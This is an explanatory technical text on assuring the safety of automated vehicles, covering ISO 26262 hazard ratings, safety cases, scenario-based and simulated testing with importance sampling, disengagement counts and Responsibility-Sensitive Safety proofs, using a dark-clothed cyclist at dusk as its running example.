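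The sum gives the *automotive safety integrity level* (*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018)). A total of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Ordinary quality management is enough for totals below 7. Every hazard at level A or above gets a safety goal, from which engineers derive the later requirements (*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020)).

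The frozen camera might score 3 for severity and 3 for exposure. In an ordinary car with driver assistance, an attentive driver would usually see the cyclist and brake, so controllability might score 2. The total would then be 8, which corresponds to level B. Higher levels require more rigorous design and testing. A suitable measure is to number every image, so that the computer detects a frozen picture within a fraction of a second and switches to another sensor. Engineers can gather evidence that this works by freezing the picture and timing the response.

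The exposure score depends on how broadly the engineers describe the situation. Cyclists at dusk are common, but cyclists at dusk on a damp road beside a side street are rare, so the narrower description could lower the score by a point. Since the camera fault is dangerous in all these situations, the engineers should rate them together.

### Nobody to control it

ISO 26262 defines controllability as avoiding harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) traces the idea in car safety to European research projects of the early 1990s. The idea suited cars in which a driver was always watching. For example, engineers could accept an engine controller fault that added up to 1.5 m/s² of unwanted acceleration for a second, because the driver would notice and brake.

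Carmakers have typically responded to a fault by switching off the failed function and warning the driver. But switching off an automated driving system leaves the car with no driver, and the only person in a robotaxi may be asleep in the back.

One answer is to give every hazard the worst controllability score, which raises the frozen camera to level C. This is cautious and feasible. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) works through the ISO 26262 analysis for a driverless vehicle that guards motorway roadworks, and concludes that the lack of supervision places exceptionally high demands on the system. But if every hazard scores 3, the score no longer helps engineers distinguish between hazards.

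*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes replacing the driver's reaction with two qualities. *Transferability* is the system's ability to fall back to a safe response, and *predictability* is how well people outside the car can anticipate what it will do. Both are worth measuring, but neither should lower a hazard's rating without strong evidence. The fallback is part of the system being assessed and may share the fault. Lowering the rating because the car is predictable would mean relying on people outside it, such as cyclists, to get out of the way.

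### When every part works

A camera may work perfectly and still give the software too little contrast to distinguish a dark coat from a dark hedge. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 26262 considers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and so implicitly treats a system as safe if it works as its designers intended.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a field it calls *safety of the intended functionality*. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing in low light, that make a working system behave dangerously. They change the design or restrict where the car drives, then test for conditions they had not thought of. The aim is to reduce the number of unknown dangerous scenarios, though nobody can count them directly.

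To protect the cyclist, the designers could add a laser scanner, which supplies its own light, or slow the car. If the car reliably detects dark-clothed cyclists only within 25 metres at dusk, it can stop in time only at speeds up to about 40 km/h, so it should drive no faster where a cyclist might ride out.

The standard sets no threshold for how much risk may remain. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), it mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, so the controllability problem arises again.

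### Unsafe control actions

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the commands that control the car, whereas traditional methods start with a component and trace what happens if it fails. Analysts draw the loops of commands and feedback between software, brakes, remote operators and surroundings, then consider four ways each command could be unsafe.

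| Problem with the command | Braking for the cyclist |
|---|---|
| Missing | The car never brakes |
| Given when it should not be | The car brakes hard for a shadow, with a van close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The car brakes only when the cyclist is 20 metres away |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car releases the brakes when the cyclist passes behind a post |

The analysts then work out how each could happen. Braking might be late because two sensors disagree and the software waits for a third image, or because the software loses track of the cyclist's movement. Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The car had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not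 predict that she would cross the car's path. No component had to break, so a list of component failures could easily have missed this problem.

Monkhouse considers this broader view of causes a likely reason for STPA's popularity in automated driving. STPA's weakness is the amount of work it takes, because the combinations of traffic, weather and software states multiply quickly. It also gives no probabilities. An analyst can show that the car could brake late, but not whether this would happen once a week or once a century, so the method should supplement testing.

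### Requirements for a learned detector

The software that recognises cyclists is usually a neural network, which learns from labelled images. No line of code defines a cyclist, so engineers cannot check the requirement by reading the program. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses this kind of component.

Hawkins (2025) works through an example with stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Hawkins starts with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and uses it to derive requirements for the detector, including that it must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins then converts these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, which the detector must reach in specified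 levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

The data must also meet requirements. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, and the engineers have to remove signs that do not exist in Britain, where the car will drive. Heavy rain is too rare in the images, so they add artificial rain. People outside the development team prepare the final test images. The chosen detector keeps its score of 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5 on a scale of image distortion.

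The chain's main value is that it is easy to follow, but some links are weak. Someone still has to establish which real fog a haze level of 0.5 represents, because the level is not a distance in metres. A detector can also meet a requirement for 95% of frames and still have a serious fault. At 50 km/h, a camera taking ten images a second records 14 while the car goes from 40 to 20 metres from the cyclist. A dark coat could cause the detector to miss the cyclist in all 14, whereas 14 independent misses in a row would be practically impossible. A detector that found 19 cyclists in all their frames and the twentieth in none could still score 95%.

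The requirement should therefore limit the share of cyclists the car detects late, for example by allowing at most one in 1,000 to come within 40 metres before the car detects them. Results for dark clothing and low light need separate limits, because an overall average would hide them.

### Putting the case together

By now the manufacturer has fault tests, detector results and an analysis of the braking commands, produced by different teams under different standards. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), covers the whole automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4, from design to operation. It exempts systems already in use or development when it came out, which should include the robotaxis then carrying passengers.

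A safety case joins these results with three elements. A *claim* is a statement that someone could show to be false. An *argument* explains why smaller claims or pieces of evidence support it, and *evidence* is a test result, analysis or record. A small, hypothetical case for the cyclist might look like this:

```
CLAIM: On streets up to 50 km/h, the car brakes in time for
       cyclists at dusk.
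|
+- ARGUMENT: Late braking comes from a fault, late detection
|  or a wrong decision. The case covers each of these.
|
+- CLAIM: No single sensor fault delays braking.
|    EVIDENCE: tests with frozen and missing camera images
|
+- CLAIM: The car detects 999 in 1,000 cyclists from 40 m.
|    EVIDENCE: recordings of cyclists at dusk that the
|    developers never used for training
|    EVIDENCE: track tests with a dark-clothed dummy
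|
+- CLAIM: The car brakes once it predicts a conflict.
|    EVIDENCE: STPA results and simulated crossings
|
+- ASSUMPTION: The brakes supply at least 4 m/s2.
     CHECK: brake data from cars in service
```

A reviewer can challenge each part separately. The brakes may slow the car by less than 4 m/s² on wet leaves, or the recordings may contain few cyclists without lights. The argument may also be incomplete, since a dirty windscreen could delay detection without any sensor fault.

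The American standard UL 4600 is specifically about safety cases. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, and now includes lorries. It prescribes topics that a safety case must address, but leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complementary, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough on their own above Level 2. A safety case can address every topic in UL 4600 and still be unsound, because the manufacturer's evidence may be poor.

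The ISO documents are also still changing. ISO/TS 5083 has been due for revision since December 2025, and ISO/PAS 8800 since February 2026.

### Two sets of guidance

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, provides reusable argument patterns. Its eight stages cover the operating context, dangerous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the last stage.

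The top claim has two parts, that the system is safe within its intended context and that it remains safe outside it. The cyclist case above covers only the first part. The manufacturer must also show, for example, that if thick fog arrives at dusk, the car detects the change and stops safely.

SACE also requires a separate argument for confidence in important inputs, such as the list of dangerous scenarios. This is its most useful feature, because even a flawless argument about the listed scenarios doesn't show that the car is safe if the team overlooked another dangerous one. The guidance takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and doesn't cover safety management after deployment.

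The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, offers objectives instead of a process. Its working group on autonomous systems (SASWG) published the fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), which developers can use with any form of safety argument. An earlier version (SASWG, 2020) divides the objectives into three levels. In the cyclist example, the lowest level would cover the detector, the middle level the cross-checks between sensors, and the highest level how the car should behave near bicycles. The group acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had yet applied the objectives to an entire autonomous system.

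### What Waymo and Aurora publish

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe for public roads. To support this, Aurora argues that they are proficient in normal driving, safe when something fails, continuously improving, resilient to misuse and attack, and made by a trustworthy company. Aurora announced that it had completed the case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, before launching the service in 2025.

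Waymo described its readiness process in 2020, dividing it into hardware, driving behaviour and operations. It has since published its approach to safety cases and its criteria for approving new software, which include predicted collision risk and behaviour around vulnerable road users.

These documents show how the companies reason, but an outsider cannot check the conclusion without the thresholds, test results and known failures. HORIBA MIRA reproduces a list of 47 driving abilities that Waymo published in 2020. The list includes keeping a safe distance from cyclists and detecting and responding to school buses. Five years later, Waymo recalled its cars for driving past stopped school buses.

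Companies have a fair reason to keep software and detailed scenarios private, since rivals could copy them. They have much less reason to withhold results. Waymo, for example, could publish how often its cars detect cyclists late without revealing how the detector works.

### How a safety case goes wrong

People who write a safety case usually want the product to pass, so they tend to collect evidence that supports it. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the writers of the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The project had an independent adviser, who failed to do the job properly.

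Independent review is still the right remedy for this bias, but the Nimrod case shows that hiring a reviewer is not enough. Reviewers need the raw results, time to study them and the power to delay a launch. They should also run their own tests. HORIBA MIRA recommends that regulators conduct or witness a significant amount of physical testing, though it says no calculation can determine the right share. In the cyclist example, a reviewer could choose the coat, the light and the side street without telling the manufacturer.

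A safety case that was right when it was signed can also become wrong when the car's software changes. For example, after Waymo released new software in August 2025, any earlier evidence that its cars stopped for school buses applied to software they no longer ran. To prevent this, HORIBA MIRA suggests rating every change for its effect on safety, agreeing significant changes with the authority beforehand, watching for harm afterwards, and being able to restore the old version.

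Rating a change is especially hard for learned components, because retraining can alter the response to any image. Suppose cyclists at dusk make up 0.5% of the test images, and a new detector finds 80% of them instead of 95%. Overall accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a small improvement on parked cars would hide the loss. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the cyclist test for each new detector, even if the update seems minor.

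### Watching the claims on the road

UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold. In the cyclist example, one indicator would be the share of cyclists that cars first detect at less than 40 metres. HORIBA MIRA similarly recommends recording failures to detect pedestrians even when they don't step into the road, because the same failure could kill a pedestrian who does.

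Such indicators reveal a problem long before the number of deaths would. If 3,000 cars each meet ten cyclists at dusk every day, a limit of one late detection in 1,000 allows 30 a day. If an update doubled that rate, the company would know by the next morning, because about 60 late detections in a day is far more than chance could explain.

A car cannot report a cyclist it never detected, so engineers have to compare cameras with other sensors and check a random sample of recordings by hand. A good score can also create false confidence. HORIBA MIRA warns that a low rate of minor events does not guarantee that major hazards are under control.

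There is little evidence that any of these remedies reduces crashes. Companies that write safety cases differ from others in many ways, so comparing their crash rates would prove little. The school bus case provides some evidence that indicators are useful. By counting violations, the Austin school district exposed a problem that a crash rate would have missed, though Waymo should have had an indicator that caught it first.

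## Testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests. A computer can run millions of simulated encounters, but the simulation may be wrong. Tests on a closed track use a real car, but a crew can stage only a few encounters. Driving on public roads tests the car in real traffic, but it rarely produces the dangerous moments that engineers most want to study.

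### From a sentence to a test

A *scenario* is a described sequence of traffic events. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario is a sentence that experts can discuss, such as "a car cuts in". A *logical* scenario expresses that sentence as variables, each with a range of values. A *concrete* scenario, the only kind that can be run, takes a single value from each range.

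| Variable | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed difference | 0 to 60 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 5 to 80 m | 30 m |
| Sideways speed | 0.3 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |

The test also needs an expected result. Under the EU's cut-in rule, a car closing at 40 km/h on a vehicle that cuts in must avoid a crash if the gap is more than 13.1 metres once that vehicle is 30 centimetres into the car's lane. Suppose the vehicle is 1.9 metres wide and starts 30 metres ahead, in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. It has to move 1.1 metres sideways to reach that point. If it moves at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks to 18 metres, so the car must avoid the crash. At half that sideways speed, the gap shrinks to less than 6 metres and the rule excuses a crash. Yet the slower move is easier to handle, because the car has an extra second to notice it. A tester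 should therefore expect more of the car than the rule requires.

Testing every combination of ten values for each of three variables takes 1,000 tests. Adding seven more variables, such as rain, light and the radius of a bend, raises the number to 10 billion.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Michigan, show one way to choose test cases in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded traffic and calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash for each combination of gap and speed difference. They left out combinations that needed less than 0.27 m/s², which they considered too easy to be useful, and those that needed more than 7.06 m/s², which they treated as physically impossible. They then drew 36 cases from the rest, including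 more that required hard braking. Each case is run three times, and the car fails if it collides in any run.

In these tests every cut-in followed the same kind of sideways path, so sideways speed was not a variable. The European Commission requires track tests with different sideways speeds, and with a motorcycle and a bicycle as well as a car. It also requires the approval authority to choose the combinations of values, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its software to a few known tests.

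### What experts and recordings miss

Scenarios can come from expert analysis or recorded driving. Transport Systems Catapult's *Taxonomy of Scenarios for Automated Driving* (2017), written for the British government, used brainstorming. Its examples of awkward situations include overtaking an unsteady cyclist riding uphill. According to the report, such lists are incomplete, because a hundred drivers might name a hundred problems and another group would add many more.

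People who brainstorm also tend to consider problems one at a time, but one event can cause several at once. A storm can reduce visibility and make people abandon their cars and flee along a motorway on foot.

A more systematic method starts from the hazard analysis. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar (2026) links each scenario to a hazard and a safety goal, so a reviewer can see which hazards have no test. But if the analysts overlooked a hazard, the tests will miss it too.

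Recordings show what people do and how often, including ordinary behaviour that an expert would not think to mention. However, they contain very few crashes, about three per million miles at the average human rate that Liu and colleagues use. Older recordings also do not show how drivers react to robotaxis. The European Commission therefore says that the values used for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in databases.

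Experts looking for unusual cases can also neglect ordinary ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test programme made up only of unusual events would therefore miss the conditions in which most of these crashes happened. The figure doesn't show that ordinary driving is especially risky, because most driving is ordinary.

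### ISO 34502 and coverage

The main standard for scenario-based testing is ISO 34502, which grew out of joint work by Japanese carmakers. Under the standard, a scenario is critical if it includes at least one risk factor. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), engineers build these scenarios by combining risk factors that affect perception, planning and control. For example, low sun might affect perception, another car cutting in might affect planning, and an icy patch might affect control. With 20 factors of each kind, there are 8,000 ways to combine one from each.

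The car should avoid a collision in every reasonably foreseeable critical scenario, or reduce the harm if a collision is unavoidable. Whether a scenario counts as foreseeable depends on the ranges set for its parameters. *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, from the Japanese carmakers' association (JAMA), combines expert analysis with recorded traffic data, and bases its ranges for cut-ins on recordings from Japanese highways.

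The standard applies only to limited-access highways and does not cover misuse, the design of controls and displays, or cybersecurity (ISO, 2022). The maker of a city robotaxi can use its method but has to work out the scenarios for cyclists, crossings and junctions itself.

*Coverage* measures how much of a logical scenario the tests have reached. Foretellix's *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario*, documentation for a commercial testing tool, lists items to track, including which side the vehicle comes from and its distance at the start. Engineers can divide each item into steps. For example, two sides, ten gaps, ten speed differences and five sideways speeds give 1,000 combinations, and testing 950 of them gives 95% coverage. Coverage helps engineers find untested combinations, but it can reach 100% without any tests in the rain if rain isn't one of the items.

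Coverage also doesn't measure how the car performed. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios, which in this example is roughly the number of boxes in which the car gets into danger. This avoids having to estimate how often each scenario occurs, but it can rank cars wrongly. Suppose one car crashes in ten boxes, each of which comes up once in 10 million trips, and another crashes in a single box that comes up once in 10,000 trips. The second car has a tenth of the dangerous volume but 100 times the crash rate. The measure is best for finding weaknesses, but deciding whether to deploy a car requires the probabilities.

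### How many runs a rare crash needs

The obvious way to estimate a crash probability is to simulate random traffic and count the crashes. If the true probability is p and there are n runs, the standard error as a share of p is:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(n·p)) ≈ 1/√(n·p)

Since n·p is the expected number of crashes, reducing the error to 10% requires enough runs to produce about 100 crashes. If the car crashes once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs, or 95 years of driving at 30 seconds per run. A thousand computers working in real time would need about five weeks, and the engineers would have to repeat the runs after any software change that could affect the result.

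*Importance sampling* reduces the work by making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Each crash counts in proportion to the ratio of the two:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) · Σ crash(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here crash(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a violent cut-in occurs in one run in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and at no other time. The true crash probability is then one in a million per run. If engineers put a violent cut-in into half of the runs, each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs they can expect 10,000 violent cut-ins and 100 crashes.

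P(crash) ≈ 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = 0.000001

The answer and the 10% error are the same as before, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

The method works this well only if the engineers know which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes once in every two million ordinary runs, perhaps from a rare software error. The true crash probability is then 50% higher, but the 10,000 ordinary runs will almost certainly contain no such crash, and the estimate will still look accurate to within 10%. If such a crash did occur, its weight would be about 2 instead of 0.0002, and the estimate would rise a hundredfold. Engineers should therefore keep a good share of the runs ordinary, and investigate if they see a single heavily weighted crash.

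The weights depend on real traffic data too. If violent cut-ins actually occur once in 2,000 runs, the true risk is five times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake.

### Traffic trained to cause trouble

Over a trip, many vehicles make decisions several times a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If the test changes too many decisions, the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless.

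*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a way to test self-driving cars among simulated drivers. These drivers normally behave like people in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The network learned by trial and error, with a reward for making the estimate of the car's crash rate more precise. Almost all moments in traffic are harmless and add nothing useful to the training, so the researchers removed more than 99% of them from the training data.

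On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After reweighting, the estimated crash rates matched those from 234 million ordinary runs, within the precision of the tests.

| Test | Ordinary runs needed | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
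| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

These figures are for a precision of 30%, which ordinary runs reach after only about 30 crashes. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They estimate that ordinary runs would have needed about 100,000 times as many tests.

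The study modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. Its estimates match the researchers' own simulated traffic on average, so any mistake in that traffic carries over into the estimates.

Liu and colleagues extended the method in 2026 to whole laps of a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts. They tested Autoware.Universe, free driving software widely used in research. Over about 3,500 laps, it had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. In separate tests of 14 driving skills, it passed six. A good result on cut-ins is evidently a poor guide to other skills. The software avoided a crash in every cut-in, though it overreacted to most of them, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where one crossed away from a marked crossing.

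The crash rate does not indicate how often commercial robotaxis crash, because they use different software. It also makes the test of the method an easy one, because a car that crashes every 330 miles would produce 100 crashes in 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation. A speed-up matters for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need 33 million miles to produce as many crashes.

Other researchers are trying to make simulated crashes more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. Its developers argue that earlier crash simulations distort how people behave, how vehicles move and how often each kind of crash occurs.

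### Checking the simulator

The European Commission requires manufacturers to compare a simulator's results with the real world, using measurements such as detection rates, speeds over time and the moment when braking starts. They must also work out which inputs affect the results most, estimate the remaining uncertainty and allow a safety margin for it. The UN's drafters were considering similar provisions in July 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

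Suppose the simulated car stops one metre short of a pedestrian, but on the track the real car needs 1.5 metres more to stop than the simulator predicts. Braking at 6 m/s², the real car would hit the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. Until the engineers correct the simulator, they should count any simulated stop with less than 1.5 metres to spare as a failure.

Sensors are harder to simulate than brakes. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the software the exact position of every object. Their crash rate therefore excludes crashes that begin with a missed detection, such as when the sensors fail to pick up a cyclist in dark clothes at dusk.

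Simulated people must also react plausibly. The simplest method is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded drivers cannot respond to the car. If the car brakes earlier than the human driver it has replaced, the recorded vehicle behind drives into it. Simulated drivers that respond to the car solve this problem if they respond as people would.

Liu and colleagues compared their simulated human drivers with Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times, with a similar mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces how people drive around each other, but weaker evidence that it reproduces how they drive around a self-driving car, since drivers may pull out more boldly in front of a robotaxi once they learn that it always brakes.

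### Generated worlds

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to generate how a scene might continue, in some cases including the camera images. An engineer could start from a recorded street and generate the same street in snow. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models, including NVIDIA's Cosmos, could make the sensor data and long stretches of human behaviour more realistic, but say that more research is needed to close the gap with reality. They did not use a world model in their tests, so their study does not measure that gap.

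Engineers could measure how far a simulation departs from reality by repeating track tests inside it. If the software first detects a dummy child at 32 metres on the track but at 40 metres in the simulated images, the simulation makes the child too easy to see. Every simulated stop with less than eight metres to spare is then in doubt.

Even if its images look realistic, the model is likely to be least reliable for events that are rare in its training data, which are often the events engineers want to test. If the car's software learned from the same recordings, it may make the same errors as the model, and the test will not reveal them.

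### On the track

Track tests use real sensors, tyres and brakes, and a crew can repeat a dangerous manoeuvre without risking anyone's life. The European Commission does not allow approval based on simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests relevant to the car's design domain, including tests of how it responds to vehicles cutting in and pedestrians crossing. Another test checks that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

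Liu and colleagues put a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for a real car to drive over. They tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. In five tests, the dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in five others, the dummy child crossed the road away from a marked crossing. The Tesla passed all ten. The tests show that the method works in practice, but they are little evidence of how safe the Tesla is, because a car that failed one such test in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time.

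A crew cannot fill a track with dozens of robotic cars, so the researchers also tested a real car running Autoware among virtual traffic. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light and the real car braked too late to avoid it. Nobody was in danger, but the software again received the virtual cars' positions directly and did not have to detect them.

### On the road with a supervisor

Companies also test on public roads with a person ready to take over. *Automated driving safety validation* (2020), a working paper by two directorates of the French government, recommends using tracks for dangerous manoeuvres and for checking simulations. It recommends open roads for ordinary driving, interactions with other people, and checking that the declared design domain suits the real conditions. Road tests also supply recordings for building later scenarios.

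Counting *disengagements*, the times the supervisor takes over from the car, is an appealing but disputed way to measure safety. California has published these counts, and Feng and colleagues cite a rate of about 2 per 100,000 miles for the best cars in 2021. They compare this with a human crash rate of 0.19 per 100,000 miles as evidence that the cars were much less safe than people, but acknowledge that critics consider the disengagement rate biased.

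That comparison isn't valid, because most takeovers may not have prevented a crash. If 3% of them did, the cars would have crashed 0.06 times per 100,000 miles without a supervisor, well below the human rate. If 30% did, the figure would be 0.6, about three times the human rate. The number of takeovers alone doesn't show what share of them prevented a crash.

The number of times a supervisor takes over depends on the route and the supervisor as well as the car. A company can lower it by testing on easier streets, or by telling supervisors to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the tests more dangerous. The count leaves out mistakes that the supervisor doesn't notice, and it can't be used for cars that drive without a supervisor. It would be more useful for companies to simulate what would have happened without each takeover and report how often the car would have crashed, along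 with the routes and the instructions given to supervisors.

### Scenarios nobody thought of

Free-moving simulated traffic can reveal problems that no one has thought to test for. In one of Liu and colleagues' laps, a vehicle strayed slightly into the car's path as it entered a small roundabout. Autoware planned a new path, hit a software error and stopped permanently. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other, so a fixed list of tests could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the error after the researchers reported it. Such a simulation can combine familiar elements in new ways, but it can't test how the car responds to a mattress falling off a lorry unless someone has programmed mattresses into it.

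Engineers can roughly estimate how much is still missing with a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. They sort recorded encounters into types and count the types seen exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of encounters estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. If 40 types have each appeared once in 200,000 encounters, the chance is 40 ÷ 200,000, or one in 5,000. A fleet with a million encounters a day would at first have about 200 a day that fit no recorded type.

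Ecologists use a related formula to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. They square the number of species seen once and divide by twice the number seen twice. If 40 types of encounter have appeared once and 16 have appeared twice, at least 40² ÷ (2 × 16) = 50 types probably remain unseen.

Both estimates assume that future driving will resemble past driving, so a company should start counting again in a new city or when it first snows. Neither shows which unseen types of encounter are dangerous. The estimates also depend on how finely engineers divide encounters into types and on whether the car's sensors and software classify each encounter correctly. When the Cruise car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, its software recorded a side impact, so an automatic count would have counted the crash as a familiar type.

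## Mathematical proof and run-time checks

Engineers can test only a limited number of encounters, but a mathematical proof can cover every combination of speeds and distances. A proof about driving usually shows that if the car follows a certain rule and other road users stay within stated limits, no collision of a specified kind will occur. It does not show whether real people stay within those limits or the real car follows the rule.

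Every such proof must assume limits on how other road users behave. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the cars on both sides steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it could rule out this danger only by staying in the car park. Proofs also leave out freak events. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of a comet that instantly stops the vehicle ahead.

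Such proofs are older than RSS. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025) describes a 1998 project in which Nancy Lynch, John Lygeros and colleagues modelled strings of automated vehicles in which one vehicle brakes as hard as it can. They proved which conditions make a crash impossible and which allow one.

### The induction behind RSS

The RSS proof works by *induction*. It shows that the car is safe at the start of the trip, and that if it is safe at one moment, it is still safe at the next. Together, these two steps prove that the car is safe throughout a trip of any length.

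The trip starts with the car either at a safe distance from everyone or at a standstill. If all the distances are still safe a moment later, there is nothing more to prove. If one has just become unsafe, the car makes the required response, such as braking at b_min or harder after the response time. The RSS distance is long enough for this response to work, so a collision can happen only if someone else breaks the rules.

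For example, suppose two cars are 20 metres apart at 30 metres per second when both begin to brake, the front car at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 6 m/s². They need 56.25 and 75 metres to stop, so the rear car will stop 1.25 metres behind the front one. After one second the gap is 19 metres and the cars need another 30.25 and 48 metres, which again leaves 1.25 metres. This margin cannot shrink while the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less. Mathematicians call a property that stays true at every step an *invariant*.

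The car therefore doesn't have to predict the next ten minutes of traffic. It can also check each road user separately and obey all the resulting restrictions together, which don't conflict because every required response is a form of braking, along the lane or across it. A car with neighbours on both sides could not obey a rule such as "move away from the nearest car".

The theorem requires the car to respond within the response time ρ, to stay within its own limits on speed, acceleration and braking, and to make the required response whenever a distance is unsafe. The written proof leaves out hidden road users and places without lanes, such as car parks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call extending it to these cases "tedious but straightforward".

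### What "not to blame" leaves out

The theorem guarantees only that the car will never be responsible for a collision, so it does not need to assume that other people drive well. If every road user followed RSS, there would be no collisions, because under RSS's definitions every collision has at least one responsible party. On a road shared with human drivers, the car could still be involved in collisions for which others are responsible.

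Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h follows at the RSS distance of 42 metres, which assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The vehicle ahead has unusually good brakes and slows at 12 m/s². In the formula's worst case, the rear car speeds up slightly during its half-second response time, then brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the stationary vehicle at 54 km/h. Under RSS, the driver in front is at fault for braking too hard, though a court might well disagree.

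Whether a car counts as "responsible" for a collision thus depends on the numbers chosen. A company could make its car blameless in more collisions, without making anyone safer, by assuming that other vehicles brake more gently. This is another reason for regulators to help choose the values.

### Checking the proof by computer

People make mistakes in long proofs, so researchers can use a *theorem prover*, which is software that checks every step. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses a prover called KeYmaera X, which handles systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

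The model has two cars moving along a lane, either one behind the other or towards each other. While the distance between them is safe, each car may have any acceleration within its limits. Once the distance is unsafe, the cars must make the RSS response. The model repeats this cycle any number of times, and the prover verified that the cars never collide.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the RSS distance is the shortest that is safe under its assumptions. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. A designer who wants shorter gaps therefore has to justify different assumptions, such as stronger brakes.

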